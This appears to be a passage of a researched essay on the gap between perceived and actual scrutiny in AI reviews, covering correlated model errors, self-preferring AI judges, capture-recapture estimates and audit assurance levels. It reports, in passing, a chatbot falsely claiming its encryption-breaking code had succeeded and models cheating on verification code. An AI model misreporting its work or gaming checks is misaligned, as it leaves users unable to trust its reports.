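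When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company. Users cannot always tell which models are alike. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

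The 60% figure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it is not a value for ρ. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, and people might choose the same ones. Still, the pattern is evidence against the idea that better models will make second opinions more independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

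Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different families helps. They had 15 models that anyone can download judge claims in five datasets, and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for models from different families (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

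By the formula, if two reviewers each miss 40% of flaws, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss only from about 25% to 22%. Replacing one of them with a reviewer that misses 30%, while ρ stays at 0.36, reduces it to 20%. The founder would therefore do better to choose a second chatbot by how many flaws it catches than by which company made it. However, short true-or-false claims are much simpler than business plans, so the correlation between full reviews could be higher or lower.

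### Panels of models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a larger panel of models adds. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it.

A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones: k / [1 + (k − 1)φ], where φ is the average correlation between the models' errors. That correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, two models are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes, three are equivalent to 1.7, and no panel of any size can exceed 2.6.

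When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If they had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time. A majority vote of the panel scored 72.0%, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best model beat the panel.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. All nine models disagreed with the annotators on 51 items, and about half of their wrong answers on those items were "contradiction". The models may have had a stricter idea of contradiction than most people do. Kohli found a similar lack of independence when the models compared pairs of responses, so the problem affects more than one kind of question.

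The founder can act on an objection that only one reviewer raises, so she needs to know how often every reviewer fails, not how often a majority does. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed together. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few problems.

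Chen also proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three reviewers look for four flaws. In the first case, all three miss the first flaw, and a different reviewer misses each of the others. In the second case, all three catch the first flaw, and a different pair of reviewers misses each of the others. In both cases, each reviewer misses two flaws, and every pair misses exactly one flaw in common. Yet all three reviewers miss one flaw in four in the first case and none in the second.

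On an easier set of questions, Chen compared 15 models. The best one answered 92.3% correctly, and at least one of the 15 was right on 96.7%. But four automatic methods for choosing which model to trust on each question captured almost none of that possible gain, and some did worse than using the best model alone. A user who gets conflicting answers also has to choose which to trust. Conflicting reviews can be easier to resolve, because an objection can point to evidence. If one chatbot in five quotes the clause that forbids leasing, the founder can read it, and it doesn't matter that the other four found nothing.

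### How alike AI reviews are

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, generated AI reviews of 60 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They used software to score how similar any two reviews of the same paper were in content and language. The average similarity was 0.811 between human reviews and 0.882 between AI reviews. The difference was even clearer in the sections on weaknesses and questions, so boilerplate summaries and praise do not explain it.

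The AI reviewers also repeated themselves from paper to paper. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. A founder who gets a second list of objections may likewise find that many of the objections could apply to any business.

Text similarity does not measure shared blind spots, though. Two reviews can raise different flaws in the same style, and two excellent reviews should be similar because both report the real problems. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). This suggests the AI reviewers shared standards, but not that they missed the same errors.

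Another of their experiments resembles what happened in *Noland*. They had a language model rewrite papers using their AI reviews, and no person checked the results. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, which Baumann and colleagues attribute to changes in style rather than better science. If the founder has one chatbot polish her plan and asks another to judge it, the second may be more favourable for reasons unrelated to whether the business can work.

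### Models that judge their own work

Asking a chatbot to check its own review is easier than finding another reviewer, but the chatbot is also the checker most likely to repeat the review's errors. Earlier researchers found that language models favour text they have written themselves. Goel and colleagues tested whether using a different model as the judge removes this bias. Nine models, given no answer key, judged other models' answers to difficult questions. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

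One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

A model can miss its own mistakes even if it isn't biased toward its own work. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers and found that less accurate models got inflated scores, because any wrong answer that matched the judge's own counted as correct. Models more accurate than the judge got scores that were too low. In the extreme case, a model that always gives the same answers and grades itself against them would give itself full marks. Real chatbots vary from one attempt to the next, so they can catch a slip such as a dropped digit, but they are less likely to catch a mistake they would make again.

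A self-check can also discard good findings, as the last stages of the AAAI-26 system may have done.

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, propose that whoever writes a critique should not also decide how much it counts. They tried this on one paper. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a critique for four people to assess, and in separate conversations it assessed critiques by four human reviewers. The trial doesn't show whether this separation helps reviewers catch more flaws, because ChatGPT never assessed its own critique and the trial didn't measure how many flaws anyone caught.

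All four people said assessing the AI's critique was easier than writing an ordinary review, and two also chose to consult the paper. But Wang and colleagues warn that agreement does not show that a review is correct.

### What makes another check more independent

New information is the surest way to remove a shared blind spot. If the founder uploads the supply contract, a second review by the same chatbot could catch a flaw that ten chatbots would miss without the contract. The lawyer in *Noland* also needed the text of the cases. A tool that checked each quotation against a legal database could have been useful even if it ran on the same model that had invented the quotations.

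It also helps if the founder starts a new conversation with memory turned off and leaves out the earlier review, her replies and any sign that she hopes to go ahead. She can present the plan as one that someone else has asked her to fund. This removes cues that a sycophantic model might follow, and Brooks's experience suggests that the earlier conversation can matter more than which chatbot is used. But hiding the author's identity cannot help when the model's review relies on the same false belief as the plan.

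Another option is to ask about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations, such as whether the contract permits leasing and whether it forbids leasing. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so Gorbett and colleagues used pairs like this to expose errors without knowing the right answers. This method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, at least one of the models gave consistent but wrong answers, which the method can't distinguish from correct ones.

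Tests that run outside the conversation depend less on anyone's opinion. A spreadsheet that recomputes the founder's cash balance each month will show when the money runs out, even if the chatbot praised the plan. But she has to check that the test is real. ChatGPT wrote working programs for Brooks at first, but when they made little progress in breaking the encryption, it falsely reported that they had succeeded. In the article reprinted by DT Next, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that language models often cheat when asked for code to verify something. The founder could run the spreadsheet herself with a repair bill large enough to bankrupt the business, and she shouldn't trust it if it still shows a profit.

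For mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean go further by accepting a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so persuasive wording has no effect. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended. A checker could verify a theorem about the founder's revenue that assumes every customer pays on time, even if some pay late.

People can add independence when they know different things or stand to lose from a mistake. The wholesaler knows the terms of the contract, and a lender will want to know what happens if customers stop paying. Kohli's calculation gave human annotators 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. That comparison is biased in people's favor because the annotators' majority defined the right answer.

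However, another person may still fail to test an idea, even with a motive to disagree. Brooks showed his work to his best friend, who soon got excited too. In *Noland*, the opposing side had a strong reason to attack the brief, but it did not alert the court to the false quotations and seems to have learned of them only from the court's order. Before Brooks turned to Gemini, the only person who helped test his claim was a mathematician at a US federal agency, who responded to his warnings by asking for proof that the attacks worked.

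### When repeated runs do help

Repetition still has some value. Even with the same model, the staged systems described earlier caught more flaws than a single prompt did. As long as the founder considers every objection, a second review cannot lower the number of flaws she hears about. Its only downsides are the time it takes and the false alarms it may add.

Whether another run helps depends on why the last one missed the flaw. Suppose two chatbots each catch 40% of the flaws in a plan on a single run. If the first has an independent 40% chance of noticing each flaw every time, three runs would catch about 78% of them. If the second notices the same 40% of flaws every time, three runs would still catch only 40%.

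Repeated checks probably help most with long documents, because a model can miss a detail on one reading and catch it on the next. Runs with different assignments should help more than identical ones. The founder could ask for one review that only recomputes the budget, another that only compares the contract with the plan, and a third that only looks for missing documents. The third might have prompted her to find the contract.

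If a third run raises a serious and correct objection that the first two missed, she has learned that another run may be worth the few minutes it takes. If it raises nothing new, she has learned less, because the plan could be sound or the chatbot could have found all it can. She would then do better to change what the reviewer can see than to ask it again.

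## How to measure the gap between perceived and actual scrutiny

Benchmarks measure how many flaws reviewers catch, and experiments measure how confident people feel, but we need both measurements for the same reviewer to calculate a scrutiny gap. The founder can't calculate her own gap from a single plan. A small-business centre that offers its clients an AI reviewer sees many plans, so it could measure the average gap for clients who use the reviewer.

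### Planting flaws and asking users

The centre would gather plans like the ones its clients write, and an experienced adviser would reject any that already had a fatal flaw. The measurement itself takes five steps:

1. Copy each plan and put one fatal flaw in the copy, such as a contract clause that forbids leasing.
2. Have a second adviser confirm that the flaw is fatal and that a careful reader could find it in the documents the AI will receive.
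3. Have the AI review the original and the copy in separate conversations, with the same instructions.
4. Show users an original and its clean review, and ask them: "If this plan had a fatal flaw, how likely is it that this review would have reported it?"
5. Count how many reviews of the altered copies report the planted flaw.

Users never see the altered copies, because a review that named the planted flaw would give them the answer. If the AI reports a fatal flaw in an original, the centre records a false alarm and leaves that plan out of the comparison.

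Suppose 100 plans remain, each with one planted flaw. On average, users estimate an 85% chance that the AI will report the flaw, but it reports only 64 of the 100. The scrutiny gap is 85 − 64 = 21 percentage points. If a plan had a 40% chance of a fatal flaw before a review that found none, these users would put the remaining risk at about 9%, when it is about 19%.

With 100 planted flaws, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 54% to 73%, so the gap could be 12 to 31 points even if we knew the users' average exactly. Planting 400 flaws would roughly halve the width of that range.

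The question should also specify the kind of flaw. If the centre plants flaws in contracts while users are thinking about budgets, part of the 21-point gap comes from a misunderstanding. It would be better to ask about budgets, contracts and customer demand separately and measure a detection rate for each.

Step 2 matters because a reviewer can't be blamed for missing something that nobody could have found. Alharbi dealt with this by leaving the contradicting evidence in each paper. For example, an edit might change a speed-up from 2.25 to 2.5 times in the abstract while the results still gave 2.25. That works for contradictions, but the flaw in the founder's plan was the missing contract, so the second adviser would have to decide whether a competent reviewer should have asked for it.

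### Scoring each answer

An average can hide errors in individual answers, so the centre should also give each answer a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the AI reported the planted flaw and 0 if it missed it, so a perfect forecaster would score zero.

Suppose every user says 0.85. For the 64 flaws the AI reported, each answer scores (1 − 0.85)², or 0.0225. For the 36 it missed, each scores 0.85², or 0.7225. The average is (0.64 × 0.0225) + (0.36 × 0.7225), or about 0.27. If every user said 0.64 instead, the average would be about 0.23. A user with no idea could answer 0.5 every time and score 0.25, which is better than 0.27.

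When everyone gives the same answer q and the detection rate is d, the expected score is:

d(1 − d) + (q − d)²

The first part depends only on the reviewer, and the second is the square of the scrutiny gap. In the example, a gap of 0.21 adds 0.044. The total is lowest when q equals d. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. This property also makes it a candidate for a training reward.

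The Brier score doesn't show which way people erred. A user who says 0.43 gets the same penalty as one who says 0.85, because both are 0.21 away from the true value of 0.64, but the first trusts the review too little and the second trusts it too much. The centre should therefore report the scrutiny gap, with its sign, next to the Brier score.

### Telling good reviews from poor ones

Users can be right on average and still have no idea which reviews to trust. Suppose 50 of the planted flaws are in budgets and 50 are in contracts, and the AI catches 48 of the first and 16 of the second. That is 64 overall, as before. Four users might judge its reviews like this:

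| User | Answer for budgets | Answer for contracts | Scrutiny gap | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 64% | 64% | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 85% | 85% | +21 points | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Chloe | 100% | 70% | +21 points | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Dev | 96% | 32% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.85 |

The last column, AUC (area under the curve), measures discrimination. It is the chance that a user gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen flaw that the AI caught than to a randomly chosen flaw that it missed, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

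Ana has no scrutiny gap, but she'd trust a review of a contract as much as a review of a budget. Chloe overestimates the AI by 21 points and still gets a better Brier score than Ana, because she knows where the AI is weaker. If Chloe could afford to have a lawyer check one part of her plan, she would choose the right part, while Ana would have to guess.

Steyvers and colleagues used both AUC and expected calibration error in their study of explanations. To calculate expected calibration error, they sorted answers into bins by stated confidence and found the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin. They then averaged the sizes of these differences, giving larger bins more weight. Mistakes that cancel out in the scrutiny gap still count in this measure. A user who said 80% for budgets and 48% for contracts, and was 16 points too low on one and 16 too high on the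 other, would have a scrutiny gap of zero but an expected calibration error of 0.16.

They also defined two gaps that are easy to confuse with the scrutiny gap. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. They assessed it by comparing the calibration error of each. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people's confidence and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their average AUC was about 0.59 or 0.60, 0.14 to 0.19 below that of the models' internal probabilities.

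Both of these gaps compare the user with the model, whereas the scrutiny gap compares the user with the reviewer's record. The centre could measure all three if it also had the AI estimate how likely it was to have caught each flaw. If the AI's estimates were better than the users', the AI would have useful information that its reviews didn't convey.

Good discrimination is harder to achieve than good calibration. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a simulated model with a 25% error rate, well-calibrated confidence and an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard 52% of its correct ones. A founder who trusted only the most convincing clean reviews could likewise get many second opinions she didn't need.

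### Separating real depth from the appearance of depth

The protocol measures the gap but doesn't show what causes it. Users might say 85% because the review looks thorough, or because they have read that the model is good. To find out how much appearance matters, the centre could vary how thorough the review looks separately from how thorough it is.

An experiment would keep the findings fixed and change only the signs of effort. Some users would get a plain list of objections. Others would get the same objections after a four-minute wait, with longer wording and a running display of the documents the AI had opened. Because the detection rate is the same for both groups, any difference in users' answers comes from the presentation.

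The centre would then keep the presentation fixed and change the real depth. One version of the reviewer might skim the plan, and the other might recompute the budget and compare the contract with the plan clause by clause. Both reviews would have the same length, tone and number of objections. The deeper one should keep whatever evidence its work naturally leaves, such as a quoted clause or a corrected total. If the centre removed that evidence, users would have no way to tell the reviews apart.

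Combining the two gives four versions. The figures below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Version | Detection rate | Users' average answer | Scrutiny gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow review, plain | 30% | 55% | +25 points |
| Shallow review, signs of effort | 30% | 75% | +45 points |
| Deep review, plain | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| Deep review, signs of effort | 70% | 80% | +10 points |

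Here the signs of effort raise users' answers by 20 points but don't change the detection rate. Real depth raises the detection rate by 40 points but users' answers by only 5. A centre that got results like these could narrow the gap for shallow reviews by removing the signs of effort, but users would then trust deep reviews too little.

This two-way experiment is a proposal, and the closest studies each cover part of it. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations and balanced it across questions, so that no length was paired with easier questions. Palod and colleagues varied the type of explanation and compared people's trust with whether the answers were correct. Participants in both studies judged answers, so neither study measured how well people believe a review can find flaws.

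Alharbi changed the real depth of reviews by adding a sentence to the instructions, which roughly doubled the detection rate, but had no users judge the results. The sentence would suit the second half of the experiment because a reader of the review never sees it. Alharbi also found that the two models gave papers higher scores but caught fewer of the planted errors when they received the figures as well as the text. With the ordinary instructions, detection fell from 11% to 6% for one model and from 18% to 14% for the other. Anyone who knew the reviewer had seen the figures would probably have expected it to catch more errors.

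The experiment could also mislead people by breaking the usual link between effort and detection. The centre should therefore check how well length and waiting time predict detection in its ordinary reviews. A 20-point effect would reflect a reasonable habit if long reviews catch 20 points more, but a mistake if length and waiting time predict nothing.

The experiment wouldn't have to be large. If users' answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 100 people for each version would give the centre an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two versions.

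### Estimating missed flaws when nobody planted any

The founder has no altered copies of her plan, but she can get two reviews and use their overlap to estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose the first review finds 12 real flaws and the second finds 10, including 6 of the first review's 12. The second review therefore found half of the flaws that the first found. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 10 are half the total, so there are about 20. Together, the reviews found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, which leaves about 4 that neither found.

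The general formula is the size of the first set times the size of the second, divided by the number of items in both, which here gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch is already marked.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces how the method reached software. In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed planting errors in a program before testing it. If testers find 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 natural ones, they have presumably found three-quarters of the natural errors too, so there were 40 and 10 remain. A year later, S. L. Basin used two testers instead of planted errors, and treated the errors the first tester found as if they had been planted. Stephen Eick and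 colleagues then applied capture–recapture to software inspections, in which several people read a design document and look for defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates that step to 1992.

Eick and colleagues didn't know how many defects their documents had, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. Briand and colleagues ran a better test, using eight versions of documents that professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected. Each version had between 15 and 29 known defects, and the researchers calculated estimates for every possible combination of inspectors. The estimates were usually too low, though one from three inspectors was 15 times the true number. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method met their accuracy standard, which was a typical error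 within 20% and no extreme outliers.

With four or more inspectors, the best methods allowed for some defects being harder to find than others. An earlier report by the same group, Briand, El Emam and colleagues' *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, found that these methods had a typical error of between 5% and 16%. The founder would therefore want at least four reviews, and should treat an estimate from two as very rough.

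*Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends giving a range instead of a single number. For the founder's two reviews, a standard approximation puts the total number of flaws between 16, the number already found, and about 25, so she may have missed anywhere from none to about nine.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

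The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose a plan has 10 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, and each review has a 90% chance of catching each easy flaw and a 20% chance of catching each hard one. On average, each review finds 11 flaws, and 8.5 of those are found by both. The formula gives 11 × 11 / 8.5, or about 14 flaws, when there are 20. By that estimate, fewer than one flaw escaped both reviews, but the average is actually 6.5.

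*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimates how many faults remain, because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions.

Shared blind spots are the extreme case. If the founder's plan had ten more flaws in documents that nobody uploaded, her two reviews would still find 12 and 10 flaws, with 6 in common, so the estimate would still be 20. The true total would be 30, with 14 unseen instead of 4.

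The more alike two reviewers are, the more complete their work seems. If the same chatbot raised the same 12 flaws twice, the formula would give a total of 12 × 12 / 12 = 12 flaws, which would leave none to find. AI reviewers may be especially prone to this. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on cancer research papers and found that they tended to emphasise the same limitations of a paper, while human experts generally named different ones. Two experts would therefore overlap less than two models, and the formula would correctly show that more flaws remained to be found.

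False alarms push the estimate up. Suppose two of the flaws on each of the founder's lists are false alarms, and no false alarm is on both lists. The lists then contain 10 and 8 real flaws, still with 6 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 13 instead of 20.

Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect on the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They used a text search to find places where one part of the proof relied on another, and compared the results with a complete index. About 82% of the search's matches were correct, and the capture–recapture estimate was 1.22 times the true number. When one of the two lists is complete and correct, the formula gives the true number divided by the share of correct matches in the other list, which here makes the estimate too high by a factor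 of 1 / 0.82 = 1.22.

Specialised reviews also inflate the estimate. If one review covers only the budget and another only the contract, they will find almost none of the same flaws, and the formula will give a huge number of hidden flaws. If they share none, it divides by zero. To estimate how many flaws are left, the founder would need at least two reviews with the same broad assignment.

If she checks each objection and uses reviews that had the same assignment, she can usually treat the result as a minimum. The result counts flaws of every size. If the reviews found only minor flaws, she has to assume that the AI misses fatal flaws about as often as minor ones to apply the result to fatal flaws.

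### When another run has nothing new to offer

The Good–Turing estimate can help the founder decide whether to ask the same chatbot again. It divides the number of things seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose she runs ten reviews in separate conversations, gets eight objections from each, and groups the objections that mean the same thing. If only 4 of the 80 objections appear exactly once, the estimate is 4 / 80, or 5%, so about one in twenty objections in the next run should be new. If 40 appeared exactly once, the estimate would be 50%, and more runs would be worthwhile.

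We can learn about things we haven't seen yet from the things we have seen only once. If an ecologist's sample has many species with only one insect each, it probably missed many other species.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this reasoning to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. A security researcher who fuzzes a program for a week and finds no failures can't conclude that it is safe, but would like to know how much evidence of safety the week's testing provides. Böhme treats each input as an insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species. If inputs keep triggering new behaviour, the testing is far from complete.

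*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that even when the fuzzer has found no errors, the estimate sets an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one. An input that exposed an error would count as a new species, so the chance of a new error can't be greater than the chance of a new species of any kind. Böhme tried the method on six open-source programs, with more than eight months of fuzzing in total, and found that the estimates had fairly little bias.

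For the founder, the limit applies only to what this chatbot would find with these documents. If the contract isn't among them, the Good–Turing estimate can fall to zero while the fatal clause is still there. Like capture–recapture, the method can't detect a shared blind spot. She can conclude from a low figure that another run is unlikely to help, but not that the plan is sound.

She also needs to run the reviews separately. If she keeps asking "anything else?" in one conversation, the chatbot will tend not to repeat itself, and almost every objection will appear only once. Böhme faced a similar problem, because many fuzzers choose new inputs based on earlier results.

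### Problems with the measurements

In the 1980s, John Musa and colleagues objected to Mills's method, arguing that planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. In the earlier example, testers found 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 natural ones. If they had caught only half of the natural errors, there were 60, and 30 remain instead of the estimated 10. Similarly, a centre that plants obvious flaws will overestimate its reviewer's detection rate and so underestimate the scrutiny gap.

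A partial solution is to put real mistakes back into documents, as researchers had done with the ones Briand and colleagues used. People had made those mistakes while writing the documents or discovered them later in development. The centre could do the same with mistakes that its clients corrected in earlier drafts. These would be more realistic than invented flaws, but they may still be easier to find than mistakes nobody has noticed, because somebody has already caught them.

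Researchers usually have an AI model judge whether a review reported the planted flaw. When people checked 40 of these verdicts for Biswas and colleagues, they unanimously upheld 39. Alharbi checked 63 and agreed with 92.1%. The AI judge in Alharbi's study was also one of the two models being tested. Alharbi agreed with 89.7% of its verdicts on its own reviews and 95.8% of its verdicts on the other model's, but the sample is too small to show whether the difference is real.

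Even an accurate judge can distort a low detection rate. Suppose it counts 8% of misses as catches and 8% of catches as misses. A true detection rate of 64% would then appear as 62%, but a true rate of 10% would appear as 16%, because there are many more misses to miscount. When a reviewer catches few flaws, a person should check every verdict that credits it with a catch.

The judge should match each reported flaw to a planted one, not just compare totals. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) found that telling GPT-5.4 how many errors to expect in a text raised its score for reporting the right number from 0.58 to 0.99 out of 1. Its score for describing the right errors stayed at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for describing the right errors rose from 0.28 to 0.51. Both results are reasons not to tell the model the number of planted flaws, since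 a real user wouldn't know it either.

For many ideas, people don't agree on what counts as a fatal flaw. Two people checked a sample of 35 flaws that Biswas and colleagues had planted in scientific papers. They agreed that 9 were too minor to report and disagreed about another 4. Opinions might differ even more about whether customers will accept older laptops. The centre could use old plans whose businesses have since failed for a well-documented reason, and see whether the AI identifies that reason. It would have to remove names and dates, in case the model's training data covered the failure. A philosophical argument may have no outcome to check against, so the centre could measure detection only for clear mistakes, such as a step that contradicts an earlier one.

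The question in step 4 may change what people believe. A founder who has never wondered what the chatbot missed may start to doubt the review when asked. The centre could instead ask her, before and after the review, how likely the plan is to have a fatal flaw. If she says 40% and then 9%, her odds of a flaw have fallen from 0.67 to 0.10, or to about 15% of what they were. She is acting as if the review would miss about 15% of fatal flaws. This assumes that she expects no false alarms and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which many people don't do.

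People can sometimes judge how thoroughly something has been checked when asked directly. In a study from 2000 cited by Briand and colleagues, software inspectors estimated what share of a document's defects they had found, and their median error was zero. But those inspectors had read the document themselves, while the founder knows only what the chatbot wrote.

To test whether asking the question changes people's beliefs, the centre could ask a random half of its users and then offer everyone a cheap hour with a lawyer. If the people who had answered the question accepted the offer more often than the rest, the question probably made them more doubtful, and the centre's average of 85% would understate how much its other users trust the review.

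## Whether models should say how deep their critique went

If a small-business centre finds that its clients overrate its AI reviewer by 21 points, it can look for a better reviewer or help clients judge the one they have. The second option may cost very little. At the end of each review, the chatbot could add a scope statement, an account of what it checked, how, and what it left unchecked. It could also estimate the chance that it missed something, or the software that runs the chatbot could print a record of its actions.

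Suppose the founder uploaded her written plan and her budget but not the supply contract, and the chatbot found no fatal flaw. Five kinds of disclosure might then read like this:

| Disclosure | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Scope statement | "I read the plan and recalculated the budget for the first 12 months. I haven't seen the supply contract, so I don't know whether you may lease the laptops." |
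| Log made by the software | "Files opened: plan.pdf, budget.xlsx. Calculations run: 3. Web searches: 0." |
| Estimated chance of a miss | "If this plan has a fatal flaw, there was about a 55% chance that I would miss it." |
| Effort label | "Deep review, 4 minutes." |
| Refusal | "I found no fatal flaw in these two files, but I can't call the plan stress-tested." |

The scope statement would lead her directly to the contract. The log contains the same clue, but she would have to notice that a file is missing from it. The estimate would make her more cautious without helping her see where to look. The effort label would show her only how long the review took, and signs of effort can raise trust without raising the detection rate.

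A chatbot that refuses to call a plan stress-tested guards against the worst misreading of its review, but the user learns little from the refusal if it appears in every review. She would get the same sentence whether the chatbot had skimmed her plan or gone through it line by line. The phrase "stress-tested" is informative only if the chatbot can apply it to some plans, and then someone has to decide what detection rate that requires.

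### What users could gain

Suppose 1,000 founders submit plans like hers. Of these plans, 200 have a fatal flaw in the budget, another 200 have one in the contract, and 600 are sound. The chatbot catches 180 of the budget flaws and raises no false alarms, but it catches none of the contract flaws because nobody uploads a contract. It therefore gives clean reviews to 820 plans, and 220 of those (27%) have a fatal flaw.

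A founder who knows only the 27% has to accept that risk or give up the idea. If a scope statement prompts her to read the contract, and she can recognise a clause that rules out leasing but finds none, her risk falls to 20 in 620, or about 3%.

The founder can't tell from the critique itself how deep it went, because a quick look and a long search can produce the same text. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Code caught about twice as many errors in astrophysics papers when it wrote scripts to check them as when it only read and replied. If both kinds of review had found nothing serious in the founder's budget, they might have looked much alike to her, but the software would have had a record of whether any scripts ran.

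Models' internal probabilities also contain information about reliability that readers don't see. In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues reworded models' explanations to match these probabilities, and readers' confidence became better calibrated and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the best reason to expect honest disclosure to work, although those readers were judging answers to questions rather than how much a review had missed.

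### Two levels of assurance in auditing

Auditors have long told readers how thoroughly they checked. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) distinguishes two levels of assurance. Its *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) explains both for sustainability reports, in which companies describe things such as their water use and emissions.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level". The auditor then gives a positive opinion that the company has prepared the information properly in all material respects. Public companies in the United States need this level of assurance for their financial statements. It is still not certainty, partly because auditors test only a selection of items.

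For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk. The auditor states the conclusion in negative form, saying that, based on the work done, nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest that the information is materially wrong. The auditor can stop after the planned procedures unless something suspicious turns up, in which case the auditor has to investigate until the question is settled.

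A clean AI review resembles limited assurance. "I found no fatal flaw" is a negative conclusion, and its value depends entirely on how much checking the model did first. A chatbot that writes "This plan is robust" is giving a positive opinion, which claims a level of assurance that it may have done no work to justify.

Two limited assurance reports could use the same careful wording after very different amounts of work. According to the IAASB, limited assurance ranges from just above the point where it adds something "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. The IAASB's guide sets no minimum for the procedures auditors carry out in response to the risks they identify.

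For this reason, a limited-assurance report also contains a summary of the work the auditor did. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) show where this summary could go and roughly what it could contain, but they don't supply model wording, because auditors might copy it and produce boilerplate. AI developers would face the same problem. If every review ends with "I considered the financial, legal and operational aspects of your plan", the founder will learn nothing about the review she received.

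Auditors may also give reasonable assurance on one part of a report and limited assurance on another, as long as readers can tell which part got which. This would suit the founder, whose chatbot could confirm the arithmetic in her budget, say only that it found no problems with her claims about customer demand, and give no conclusion about the contract.

Professional standards dictate what an auditor must do before using either wording, and an auditor who skips the work risks a lawsuit. No comparable standard dictates what a model must do when a user clicks a button labelled "deep review", so the comparison with auditing makes AI review look more accountable than it is.

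### Whether readers notice the difference

The audit expectation gap is the difference between what readers expect of an audit and what auditors can reasonably accomplish. In a review of the research, Quick reports that studies find this gap most often in fraud detection. It closely resembles the scrutiny gap, because readers expect an audit to find problems that it may not be able to find.

Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, tested whether readers take the level of assurance into account. In the study, 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, read the same passage on water use by a fictional electronics company. Some participants also read a report giving reasonable assurance, and others read one giving limited assurance. All then rated their confidence in the passage on an 11-point scale.

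| Assurance level | Auditors' confidence | Investors' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 7.52 | 7.38 |
| Limited | 5.80 | 6.49 |
| Difference | 1.72 | 0.89 |

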